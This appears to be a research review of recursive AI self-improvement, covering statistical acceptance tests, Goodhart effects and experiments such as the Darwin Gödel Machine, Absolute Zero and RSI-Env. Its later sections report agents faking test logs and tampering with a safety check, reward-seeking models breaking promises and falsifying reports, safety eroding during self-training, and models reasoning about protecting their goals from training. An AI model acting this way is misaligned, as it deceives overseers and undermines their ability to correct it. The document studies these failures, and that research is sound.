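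A better reply than hoping for independence is to design checks that don't need it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a self-improving system a total error budget δ and spend a smaller part of it on each test. Test number k may wrongly approve a change that brings no improvement with probability at most

α(k) = δ / [k(k+1)]

These amounts add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test has an allowance of 0.025 and the hundredth about 0.000005. The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, even if one round affects the next.

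The later tests need more evidence, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose developers want a 90% chance of recognising a change that really raises the score by two percentage points. By a simple formula from Wu and colleagues, about 59,000 test problems are enough for the first test and about 126,000 for the hundredth. Both numbers are large, but the hundredth test needs only about twice as many problems to meet a standard 5,000 times stricter. In one of their simulations, a program adopted any change that looked better on eight practice problems, and in 76.5% of runs it accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

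The guarantee holds only if people declare the measure of improvement, the measure stays the same throughout, and the system cannot alter the evaluator or the records. An AI that keeps choosing new things to get better at fails the second condition if the measure is the capability it is trying to improve. But a developer could instead fix a measure of safe conduct and require every new version to score higher on it, or at least not fall below a set level, while leaving the AI free to choose its other aims. Requiring a set level would need a slightly different test, and the result would only be as good as the measure of safe conduct.

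Developers can also recover from a failure if they keep old versions. If they discover at generation 60 that generation 40 contained a mistake, they can go back to a version from before it. They lose the work done since then, and they need to notice the mistake before the faulty version does something that restoring an old version cannot undo.

### Fixed targets and Goodhart's law

Under the usual form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This suggests that giving every self-improvement loop a fixed target would address these worries less than one might hope.

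Part of the problem is that a useless change can score well by luck. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 changes to itself, of which ten raise its ability by two points and the rest do nothing. If the test it uses to measure ability has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best-scoring useless change will typically show a gain of about 6.5 points, and the best-scoring useful one about 5. If the AI chooses the change with the highest score, it will usually choose one that does nothing. This problem gets worse as the AI tries more changes.

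*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured a similar effect in question-answering and programming agents that revised their own harnesses. When the agents kept any change that raised the score on a fixed set of problems, 45.59% of the changes they kept were worse than what they replaced. A stricter statistical test cut this to 2.78% and produced the highest average final gain of the methods compared, 24.84 percentage points. These errors came from chance and from reusing the same problems, so better statistics can largely fix them.

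Better statistics won't help when the measure itself is wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again and again. Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot really has collected a lot of dirt. A stronger optimiser is more likely to discover such a trick, so a measure that worked for the first version of a system may fail for the tenth. Researchers have also observed this kind of reward hacking in practice.

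Amending the AI's goal doesn't always work either. Salib imagines a powerful AI that is told to remove the dust from one room and takes the furniture apart to reach every speck. If its instructions protect the furniture, it might use up vast resources checking for dust it has already removed. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can keep its goal of a high chess score while tampering with the program that reports the score.

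Still, people know a fixed target in advance, so they can study how it might fail, prepare a second test that the AI never sees, and investigate if only one score rises. An AI that chooses its own goal may also choose how to measure its progress, and could pick a score that is easy to raise. People would then have to work out afterwards what a proper test would have been.

### What a fixed target would change

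One way to tell the hazards apart is to imagine giving the same AI, with the same power to change itself, a fixed test to pass. Its developers would have a much better idea of where to look for surprises and could prepare tests of the relevant skill in advance. The AI would also be less likely to spend months becoming good at something nobody wanted, such as manipulating people, though it might still learn to do so as a means of passing the test. The hazards that a fixed test would reduce come from the lack of a set target, and they call for human control over the direction of improvement, or at least over which directions are off limits.

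Even with a task set by humans, an AI could gradually lose its intended goals, because each new version could differ from the last in ways the test didn't measure. It could also weaken its own evaluator, and it would still have the incentive that Omohundro described. These risks come from self-improvement itself, or from giving a capable system any goal. Requiring approval between generations, keeping the evaluator out of the AI's reach and limiting the number of unchecked rounds address them more directly than setting a task does.

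A fixed target could even make one hazard worse, because selecting a hundred generations by the same score will favor systems that exploit its flaws far more strongly than selecting each generation for something different. If these arguments are right, a rule that allowed self-improvement toward a set task but banned the open-ended kind would leave most of the danger in place.

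## Experiments on capability with and without a human target

Experiments could address some of the disagreement over self-chosen goals by testing whether an AI that picks its own aims improves about as much as one with a fixed target. Few experiments have compared the two directly. Most self-improving systems leave one part of the goal open and keep the rest fixed, so their results are evidence only about that part.

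### A free search for a fixed score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such a proof for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes an agent's harness and never its weights. It began with one coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

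Each round starts with a parent drawn from the archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score, falls with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, describes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The resulting child attempts ten coding problems, then fifty more if it can still edit code. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

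After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench agent had acquired finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. Twice in its line of descent, at rounds 4 and 56, a new version scored below its parent. As in the maze argument, a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both versions and lost everything that descended from them.

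Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The Polyglot figures here come from the fifty problems used during the search, not the full benchmark.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
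| Archive, but always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive the system barely improved, which is fairly convincing evidence that keeping old versions helps. The full system's advantage over always picking the top scorer is less certain. On Polyglot it is four problems out of fifty, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on that benchmark. Those three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, which probably explains why they didn't do more.

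All of these versions aimed to raise the same score, so the comparison supports the search method but doesn't show whether the agent should have picked the score. People chose the benchmark used to score the agents and wrote the rule that determined which agents entered the archive. The agent chose only what feature to build next. "Open-ended" in the paper's title therefore describes the search, and the improvement was task-anchored by the definitions used here.

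Some of what the agents learned carried over to other tests and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without practising on it, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with that model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced its original model, its advantage over the starting agent shrank to 1.3 points, or about three exercises. The archive records every change, so the researchers could also trace misconduct, such as the faked test logs described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

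Later systems have scored much higher. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, report 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot. They used newer models and a method that compares the records of every agent produced so far before proposing a change. They had noticed that in one run of an earlier method, the agents together could solve nine more of sixty problems than the best single agent. The free search had found useful tricks but had not combined them in one agent. In their work, too, the goal was a benchmark picked by people.

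### Letting the agent edit the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns test logs into an instruction about what to change. This works well for coding, because an agent that becomes a better programmer also becomes better at reprogramming itself, but getting better at a task like writing poetry has no such benefit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project with the same lead researcher, combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program and lets the agent edit all of it.

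Making the procedure editable made little difference on Polyglot, where the median over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly what the older system had achieved. It made more difference on other tasks. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score rose from zero to 71%. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came from learning the format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of zero, but it reached 59% after the researchers rewrote its fixed procedure for this task. The difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant. The editable version therefore probably did about as well as one that people had adapted by hand, which is still useful if it saves them that work.

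Another task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that would get the robot's body as high as possible, and it nearly always wrote one that made the robot jump. The hand-adapted system often wrote one that only made the robot stand tall. People had set both tasks but had not told the agent about jumping.

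Another experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving things in general. The researchers took the evolved agents from these runs, froze the part that proposes changes, and used it to produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within fifty rounds, the best graders' scores rose from zero to 63%. The original, unevolved improver typically made no progress in the same number of rounds. Carrying over only the part that proposes changes produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points for carrying over only the part that does the task. The evolved improvers had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for theories about why earlier changes had failed.

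This is some of the best evidence so far that skill at self-improvement can itself improve and be useful in an unfamiliar field. But the advantage looks temporary. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, agents that inherited an evolved improver reached 64% and agents that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

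They also prevented the agent from changing the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The agent could therefore rewrite nearly everything about how it improved but could not change what counted as improvement. As a next step, they suggest letting the tasks change along with the agent.

### Practice problems that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves a different part of the goal to the model. It trained one language model in two roles, a proposer that invents coding problems and a solver that answers them. This is a form of self-play, in which a model generates its own training experience, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The training used no problems or answers written by people, except one trivial program that returned its input.

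Every problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs each proposed program to check that it works and gives the same output twice, and later runs code to check the solver's answer.

In one case the model proposed a program that searches a list for a run of consecutive numbers adding up to a target. The solver received the program and its output, 1, and had to find an input that would produce it. It tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, traced the program step by step and found that this would not work. After several more failures it arrived at the list 2, −1, 1 with the same target. This differed from the proposer's input, but the program returns 1 for it, so the answer counted as correct.

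The proposer needs a reason to set useful problems, because it could otherwise set the same easy one for ever. Let s be the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that succeed. The proposer's reward r is then

r = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − s, otherwise

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds twice, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If it succeeds seven times, the reward is only 0.125, and if it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds once. As the solver improves, problems that used to give high rewards give lower ones, so the proposer has to find harder problems.

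A small model specialised in coding improved from 40.2 to 50.4 under this training, on a scale that averages its coding and mathematics scores. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues stress that it beat the best earlier model of the same size trained by similar methods on human-written problems, which scored 48.6. But the two models had different starting points. When training started from the same general-purpose model that the earlier one was built on, self-set problems raised the score from 39.8 to 46.8, a little less than the earlier model had reached with 57,000 human-written problems. When it started from the coding model, self-set problems did much better than the human-written sets in the comparison, the best of which reached 44.3. It seems that a model can learn about as much from its own problems as from a human collection,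 at least where a program can check the answers.

The model's choice of problems may not have contributed much to the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, it still invented problems but didn't learn which ones were worth setting. The final score was 1.4 points lower, a fifth of the total gain of 7.0. When they cut the three types of problem to one, the score was 3.5 points lower. The variety that people had designed into the exercise therefore mattered more than what the model learned about choosing problems.

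People also decided that the model should practise reasoning about short programs, and they set the criteria for a good problem. The model chose the individual problems, and Python checked the answers. The model had less freedom than if it had chosen what to become good at, more like a pupil who makes up her own exercises for a subject she has been assigned.

The reward also can't distinguish problems that teach something useful from those that are merely difficult, because it is based on the solver's success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore scores a proposed problem by comparing the direction in which training on it would push the solver's weights with the direction in which training on a set of reference problems would push them. For coding, the reference set is a fixed outside collection of problems with known solutions. The proposer never sees that collection, but its reward depends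 on it, so an outside target is again used to determine which problems are worth training on.

Researchers have since applied the approach to longer tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer works through a task in a simulated environment before setting it, and the solver is judged against the outcome the proposer reached. Training on these tasks was nearly as effective as training on human-written ones. It also worked as a first stage before training on human-written tasks, which suggests that combining the two may be better than choosing between them.

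These successes depend heavily on having a reliable judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how, in subjects where no program can check an answer, a model left to propose tasks tends to drift towards tidy, familiar ones and neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors. It also can't adjust the difficulty, because a success rate is meaningless without a way to judge success. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic study in which self-play usually collapsed once the filtering of training data failed or the reward no longer reflected reality. An AI with complete freedom over its goals would often be working in such subjects.

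### Tasks that a model sets and grades

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, sees the screen, controls the keyboard and mouse, and learned the basics largely from recordings of people playing. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tried to improve it in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played, without any further human play. One copy of Google's Gemini model looked at the game and suggested a task, and SIMA 2 attempted it. Instead of a program checking the answer, another copy of Gemini watched the video and gave a score from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

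The team first tested the grading separately, with a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. But Gemini's scores were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so an agent that had only learned what Gemini scores highly would show the same improvement. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos. This helps, but a small set can't cover every way an agent might earn high scores without doing the task.

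The full experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, had a better test. People told the trained agent to advance through the game's technology tree, the sequence in which players unlock new things to build. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This result depends much less on Gemini's judgments, because it is easy to check whether the agent built a shelter.

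However, Gemini did not choose the tasks entirely on its own. The team had told it to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, such as crafting and building, and it could identify the agent's weaknesses and set more practice on them. It did this with ASKA's unusual crafting menu, which the agent eventually mastered. Gemini also did most of the judging, and the agent chose none of its tasks, so "self-improvement" here describes the group of models more than any one of them.

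In a further trial, the agent practised finding things in photorealistic city scenes generated by another model, and then did better on most of a set of similar tasks in natural landscapes. This suggests it had learned something general about navigation, although Gemini again judged the results. The SIMA Team did not compare practice on tasks chosen by Gemini with the same amount of practice on tasks chosen by people.

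### Varying how much of the goal people specify

RSI-Env, an environment built by Qu and colleagues, comes much closer to that comparison. Every run started from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion adjustable weights, in a bare harness that could run commands and summarise its own history. The agent could retrain the model, rewrite the harness, or do both, in ten rounds of up to three hours each. In the self-improvement runs, each new version took over the next round once the outside controller had accepted it, so the process could be recursive. The controller accepted any valid version that ran, even if it performed worse than the previous one.

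As discussed earlier, the open instruction let the agent choose its own direction, the directed one named a broad ability (reasoning, knowledge, or "agentic" work, meaning multi-step jobs that use tools), and the guided one named a benchmark. Only the guided agents could ask for a benchmark score, which took some time. The others had to write their own tests.

The researchers measured the results on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, and AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical computing jobs, each counted as done if the agent completed it at least once in three tries. The researchers also used 500 short questions from SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. The table gives scores in per cent for the runs in which the system improved itself, with the change from the starting score in brackets. For the guided runs,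 it shows only the score on the benchmark named in the instructions.

| Instruction | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open | 73.2 (+8.0) | 56.7 (+3.3) | 9.0 (−3.4) | 77.2 (−4.8) |
| Directed: reasoning | 69.2 (+4.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 6.7 (−5.7) | 80.0 (−2.0) |
| Directed: agentic work | 70.2 (+5.0) | 70.0 (+16.7) | 14.6 (+2.2) | 80.0 (−2.0) |
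| Directed: knowledge | 53.0 (−12.2) | 66.7 (+13.4) | 5.6 (−6.8) | 88.0 (+6.0) |
| Guided: AIME 2026 | | 60.0 (+6.7) | | |
| Guided: Terminal-Bench 2.1 | | | 18.0 (+5.6) | |
| Guided: SimpleQA | | | | 65.6 (−16.4) |

The open run had the highest GPQA Diamond score of the four runs that had no benchmark to target, but it got worse at factual questions and practical computing. Each directed run improved on at least one benchmark related to its instruction and got worse at something else. Across the four runs, eight scores rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. All the agents had instructions to preserve their existing abilities, but an agent that has to write its own tests will notice a loss only if it tests for it.

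Naming a benchmark produced the highest Terminal-Bench score but by far the lowest SimpleQA score, well below where the system had started. An agent with access to its SimpleQA score still ended up with a much worse system, and the controller had no basis for stopping it. A fixed target evidently offers little protection if nothing in the loop rejects versions that score worse on it.

The open run also involved less self-improvement than its setting suggests. In almost 29 hours and 454 tool calls, the agent adopted one change to its harness and no new weights. It kept testing and studying its failures afterwards but adopted no further changes. The gain on GPQA Diamond therefore came from a single change, so the run gives no evidence that gains build on each other when an AI picks its own direction.

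The knowledge run is a better example of recursion because one improved version produced the next. A change to the harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%. In the same run, the score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that also draws on knowledge, fell by 12.2 points.

### Self-improvement compared with outside teachers

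Qu and colleagues repeated all seven instructions with stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, as teachers. The teachers changed the same starting system but never changed themselves, so their runs were not recursive. The stronger models often did not do better than the self-improving system. In the open setting, Sol lowered the system's scores on all four benchmarks, including by 16.6 points on AIME. Astra raised scores by 5.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 6.7 on AIME, with smaller losses on the other benchmarks than the self-improving system had.

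In the directed runs, self-improvement beat both teachers on GPQA Diamond with the reasoning instruction, on Terminal-Bench with the agentic instruction, and on SimpleQA with the knowledge instruction. Some of these margins were tiny, such as the one on GPQA Diamond, where self-improvement scored 69.2% and Astra 68.7%, a difference of one question. With a named benchmark, the results were again mixed. Sol reached 70.0% on AIME, ten points above self-improvement, which came first on Terminal-Bench and last on SimpleQA.

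This doesn't show that a system is the best judge of its own needs, because the teachers worked for much less time. In the open and directed runs, self-improvement used 25 to 29 of its 30 hours, Astra used four to seven, and Sol used little more than one. An accepted change ended the round, and in three of those four runs Sol used up its ten rounds by submitting ten quick changes to the harness. Neither teacher adopted newly trained weights in these settings. A fair comparison would need to make the teachers work for as long as the system they were teaching, or at least stop them from using up their rounds on quick changes.

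### How far one run can be trusted

Each cell in the table comes from one run, and Qu and colleagues report no error bars. The results therefore mix the effect of the instructions with two kinds of chance. The final system may have scored well on the test questions by chance, and the agent may have happened on a good idea that it would miss in another run.

The first sort is fairly easy to estimate. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error is 3.4 points for the starting system and 3.1 points for the open run. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. The gain of 8.0 points is therefore 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the two that researchers usually require.

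This is probably too pessimistic, because both systems answered the same questions. Suppose the changed system got 28 questions right that the original had missed, and missed 12 that the original had got right. The standard error would then be 3.1 points, and the gain would look reliable. The paper gives only totals, so the true standard error could be anywhere between these figures.

Averaging over repeated attempts would reduce the error further, and Qu and colleagues say that they averaged three attempts at each question. But every published AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30, and every GPQA Diamond score is a whole number of questions out of 198, whereas averages of three attempts should usually fall between whole numbers. The scores may come from one attempt, or from some rule that combined three attempts into a single result, so it would be unwise to assume that averaging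 removed much noise.

Noise could account for nearly all of the differences on AIME. The open run's gain of 3.3 points is one problem. Even the agentic run's gain of 16.7 points, or five problems, is only about 1.3 standard errors if the errors are independent. The instructions also do little to explain the order of the results. The run aimed at AIME finished with 60.0%, behind the runs aimed at agentic work and knowledge, and the run aimed at reasoning gained nothing.

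The Terminal-Bench result for the guided run is similar. It completed 16 jobs and the starting system completed 11, a difference of about one standard error. The 16.4-point fall on SimpleQA is about six standard errors, too large to be bad luck with the questions, so that system was worse at SimpleQA. This doesn't show that naming the benchmark made it worse, because a second run with the same instructions might have avoided the problem.

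Researchers can measure this second sort of chance only by doing more runs, not by improving the test set. Suppose scores from repeated runs under the same instructions have a standard deviation of five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two settings, researchers would need about sixteen runs of each. At 30 hours a run, each setting would take twenty days of continuous running on a single cluster. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be expensive for a university group.

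Even with more runs, the open setting would still be at a disadvantage, because people chose the benchmarks. If an agent spent its thirty hours becoming much better at, say, explaining its mistakes, none of the four benchmarks would show it. Testing a wider range of abilities would be fairer to the open runs and reveal more of what the other runs had lost. The researchers would have to choose the tests before the runs began, since almost any agent will show improvement on something if there are enough tests.

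## Experiments on what goes wrong during self-improvement

Qu and colleagues scored their agents only on ability, so an agent that had become less honest, or more likely to help with a crime, could still have earned the same scores. Other researchers have looked for such changes and found them both in systems that worked towards a target set by people and in systems that made up their own tasks.

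### Cheating on a check that people wrote

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked to raise a coding score that people had chosen. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory, reports that some agents claimed to have tested their code when they had run no tests. These false claims stayed in the agents' working records, and the agents later treated them as proof that their changes had passed.

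The researchers then wrote a score that measured how often an agent made up such test results, and told the system to improve the score. Many of the solutions addressed the problem. In other cases the agent interfered with the check, against explicit instructions, and one of these versions got a perfect score. This is reward hacking of a safety measure, and it is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a self-improving system to raise its own safety score.

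The archive's record of changes exposed the cheating, and Zhang and colleagues ran all the experiments in sandboxes under human oversight. Sakana AI describes individual cases but gives no rate, so it is hard to know how common the cheating was.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a high score, as long as the scoring matches the developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its output.

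To change those beliefs, the researchers trained one copy of a model on a large set of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. They then gave both copies a programming job in which each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

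The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability, with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

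The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted completion did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader wanted honesty made it behave much better. Such a model might therefore pass a safety test because it expects the test to reward good conduct, and then behave differently elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues also used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is right. They trained 36 copies of each of four saved versions of the model, setting the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the way the models resolved conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively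 little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

Reward hacking seems to correlate with this tendency. On one of the style questions, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. A self-improvement loop that rewards a hack and then trains on it may make the model adapt more to its grader in general, which is worse than teaching it a single hack.

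o3 was not improving itself in these experiments, since people ran the training and chose the graders. The results matter here because a system that retrains itself on scored tasks would use much the same kind of training. They may not hold for every model, though. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this stage of training, and found no such effect. That was a project for a course, and a difference in the amount or kind of training could explain the result, but it is a reason not to treat the o3 trend as a law.

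### Safety lost on the way to a better score

Cheating and reward-seeking both concern the agent's target, but an agent can also become less safe in ways unrelated to its target, because nobody is measuring them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for this in agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

For the memory test, an agent built on a large Qwen coding model worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed fixed. For the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement of steps that scored best on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. People had chosen both benchmarks. The researchers asked each agent to write harmful code before and after it went through this process, and they also tried adding an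 instruction to take more care.

| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is more striking, because the agent had refused nearly everything beforehand and had since only fixed software faults. It isn't clear how much of the fall in refusals came from what the agent had learned. Any long set of coding notes might distract a model from considering whether to help, and a comparison with irrelevant notes of the same length would settle that. The cause of the workflow result is clearer. The winning workflow made three attempts at each problem and picked one, favouring detailed answers. That is sensible for ordinary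 programming, but when the request was harmful it tended to select the most harmful attempt.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In 71.8% of cases on average, seven leading models given these histories chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, they never chose such actions. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not as rules cut the average to 51.4%.

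The researchers had written those histories by hand, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a misleading memory but not how often they would acquire one. A simulation of 100 customer-service exchanges partly answers that question. The agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund between exchanges 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and it behaved much less safely at the next test. A check every hundred exchanges would not have caught the change until the simulation ended.

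The results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 cases, an agent made a tool for a harmless job and then had the chance to reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The worst model did so in 76%, the figure given in the paper's introduction. Shao and colleagues give no earlier rate for comparison, so these results may reflect how carelessly the models already wrote code. The same applies to a test with 371 samples of outside software containing hidden malicious code, where even the best model refused only 7.28%. Most of that model's failures came from not checking, since it refused 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

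### Tasks that the model sets itself

The best-known alarming output from a system that invents its own tasks comes from Absolute Zero, the model that sets itself programming puzzles. Zhao and colleagues reported that a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In one example, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote while inventing a puzzle that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

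This result is easy to overstate. The part of the model that proposes puzzles gets the highest reward when the solver nearly always fails, so the stated aim of outsmarting a machine closely matches what it was trained to do. The reward did not call for contempt for humans, but that contempt appeared in only one sentence, and all the model did afterward was write a puzzle.

Shao and colleagues' measurements of the same system are better evidence. They tested four Absolute Zero models built on Qwen models before and after self-training, and all four became less safe. They also repeated the training on two of the smaller Qwen models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent's collapse was sudden. After self-training, one model responded safely to 59.5% of harmful prompts. A short course of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still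 lower than before self-training. They found this kind of decline even when the material a model generated for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful.

Two other systems that set their own tasks showed the same decline. AgentGen invents environments and planning problems for a model to practise on. SEAgent, which operates a computer, sets itself harder tasks to correct its recent failures. After this training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

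The study doesn't establish that the self-chosen tasks caused the loss of safety. It mainly compares each model with its earlier version, and further training on ordinary human-written material can also weaken a model's refusals. Some of the Absolute Zero models also began as base models, which have had little training in refusing anything. The study does show that a model can become less safe while it practises on tasks it made up, and the memory and workflow results show that this can also happen with tasks people chose. The sizes of the losses aren't comparable, because the models and the safety tests differ.

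In all these systems, something outside the model, or at least a fixed rule, still determined what counted as success. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed both. A small Qwen model with 2 billion weights answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and moral dilemmas, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without being told what criteria to use. Training then favoured the answers it had rated highly.

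Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and got very different results. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, another a party loyalist, and another strings of hyphenated nonsense. One model learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks, a form of reward hacking against itself. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a stronger model might have steadier preferences. Zhong also told the model in half of the runs that it could use the reward to shape itself, and in the other half only asked it to grade its answer. But the 30 runs within each half differed only in chance events during training and still ended up different from one another, so studying the starting model probably would not have shown which of these characters would emerge.

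### Models that reason about their own training

Højmark and colleagues had to plant beliefs about the grader, but models also form such beliefs on their own. OpenAI has described models that, by the end of capability training, reasoned so elaborately about tests and grading that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model can also guess wrong about what a test rewards. It might correctly recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but still conclude that the test rewards obedience.

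Some models also consider what training will do to them. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to evidence that models sometimes act based on how their actions will affect later versions, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. A model that reasons this way might protect goals its developers wanted, but it could equally protect bad ones.

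Suppose a model believes one answer is right but training rewards another. Training shifts a model away from whatever produced a low score, so giving the honest answer could make the model less honest in future. The model might therefore give the rewarded answer to keep its honesty from being trained away. Anyone who saw only the answer would mistake this for ordinary reward-seeking.

Everitt and colleagues' theory predicts something like this for an agent that judges changes to itself by its current goals. In ordinary training, such a model can influence its successor only through its answers. In a self-improvement loop, it might also write the training data and tests, giving it far more direct ways to protect a goal, good or bad.

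### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

It may seem odd that practice on Python puzzles should affect whether a model helps criminals. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this can happen with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, the change in its average level T is

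ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

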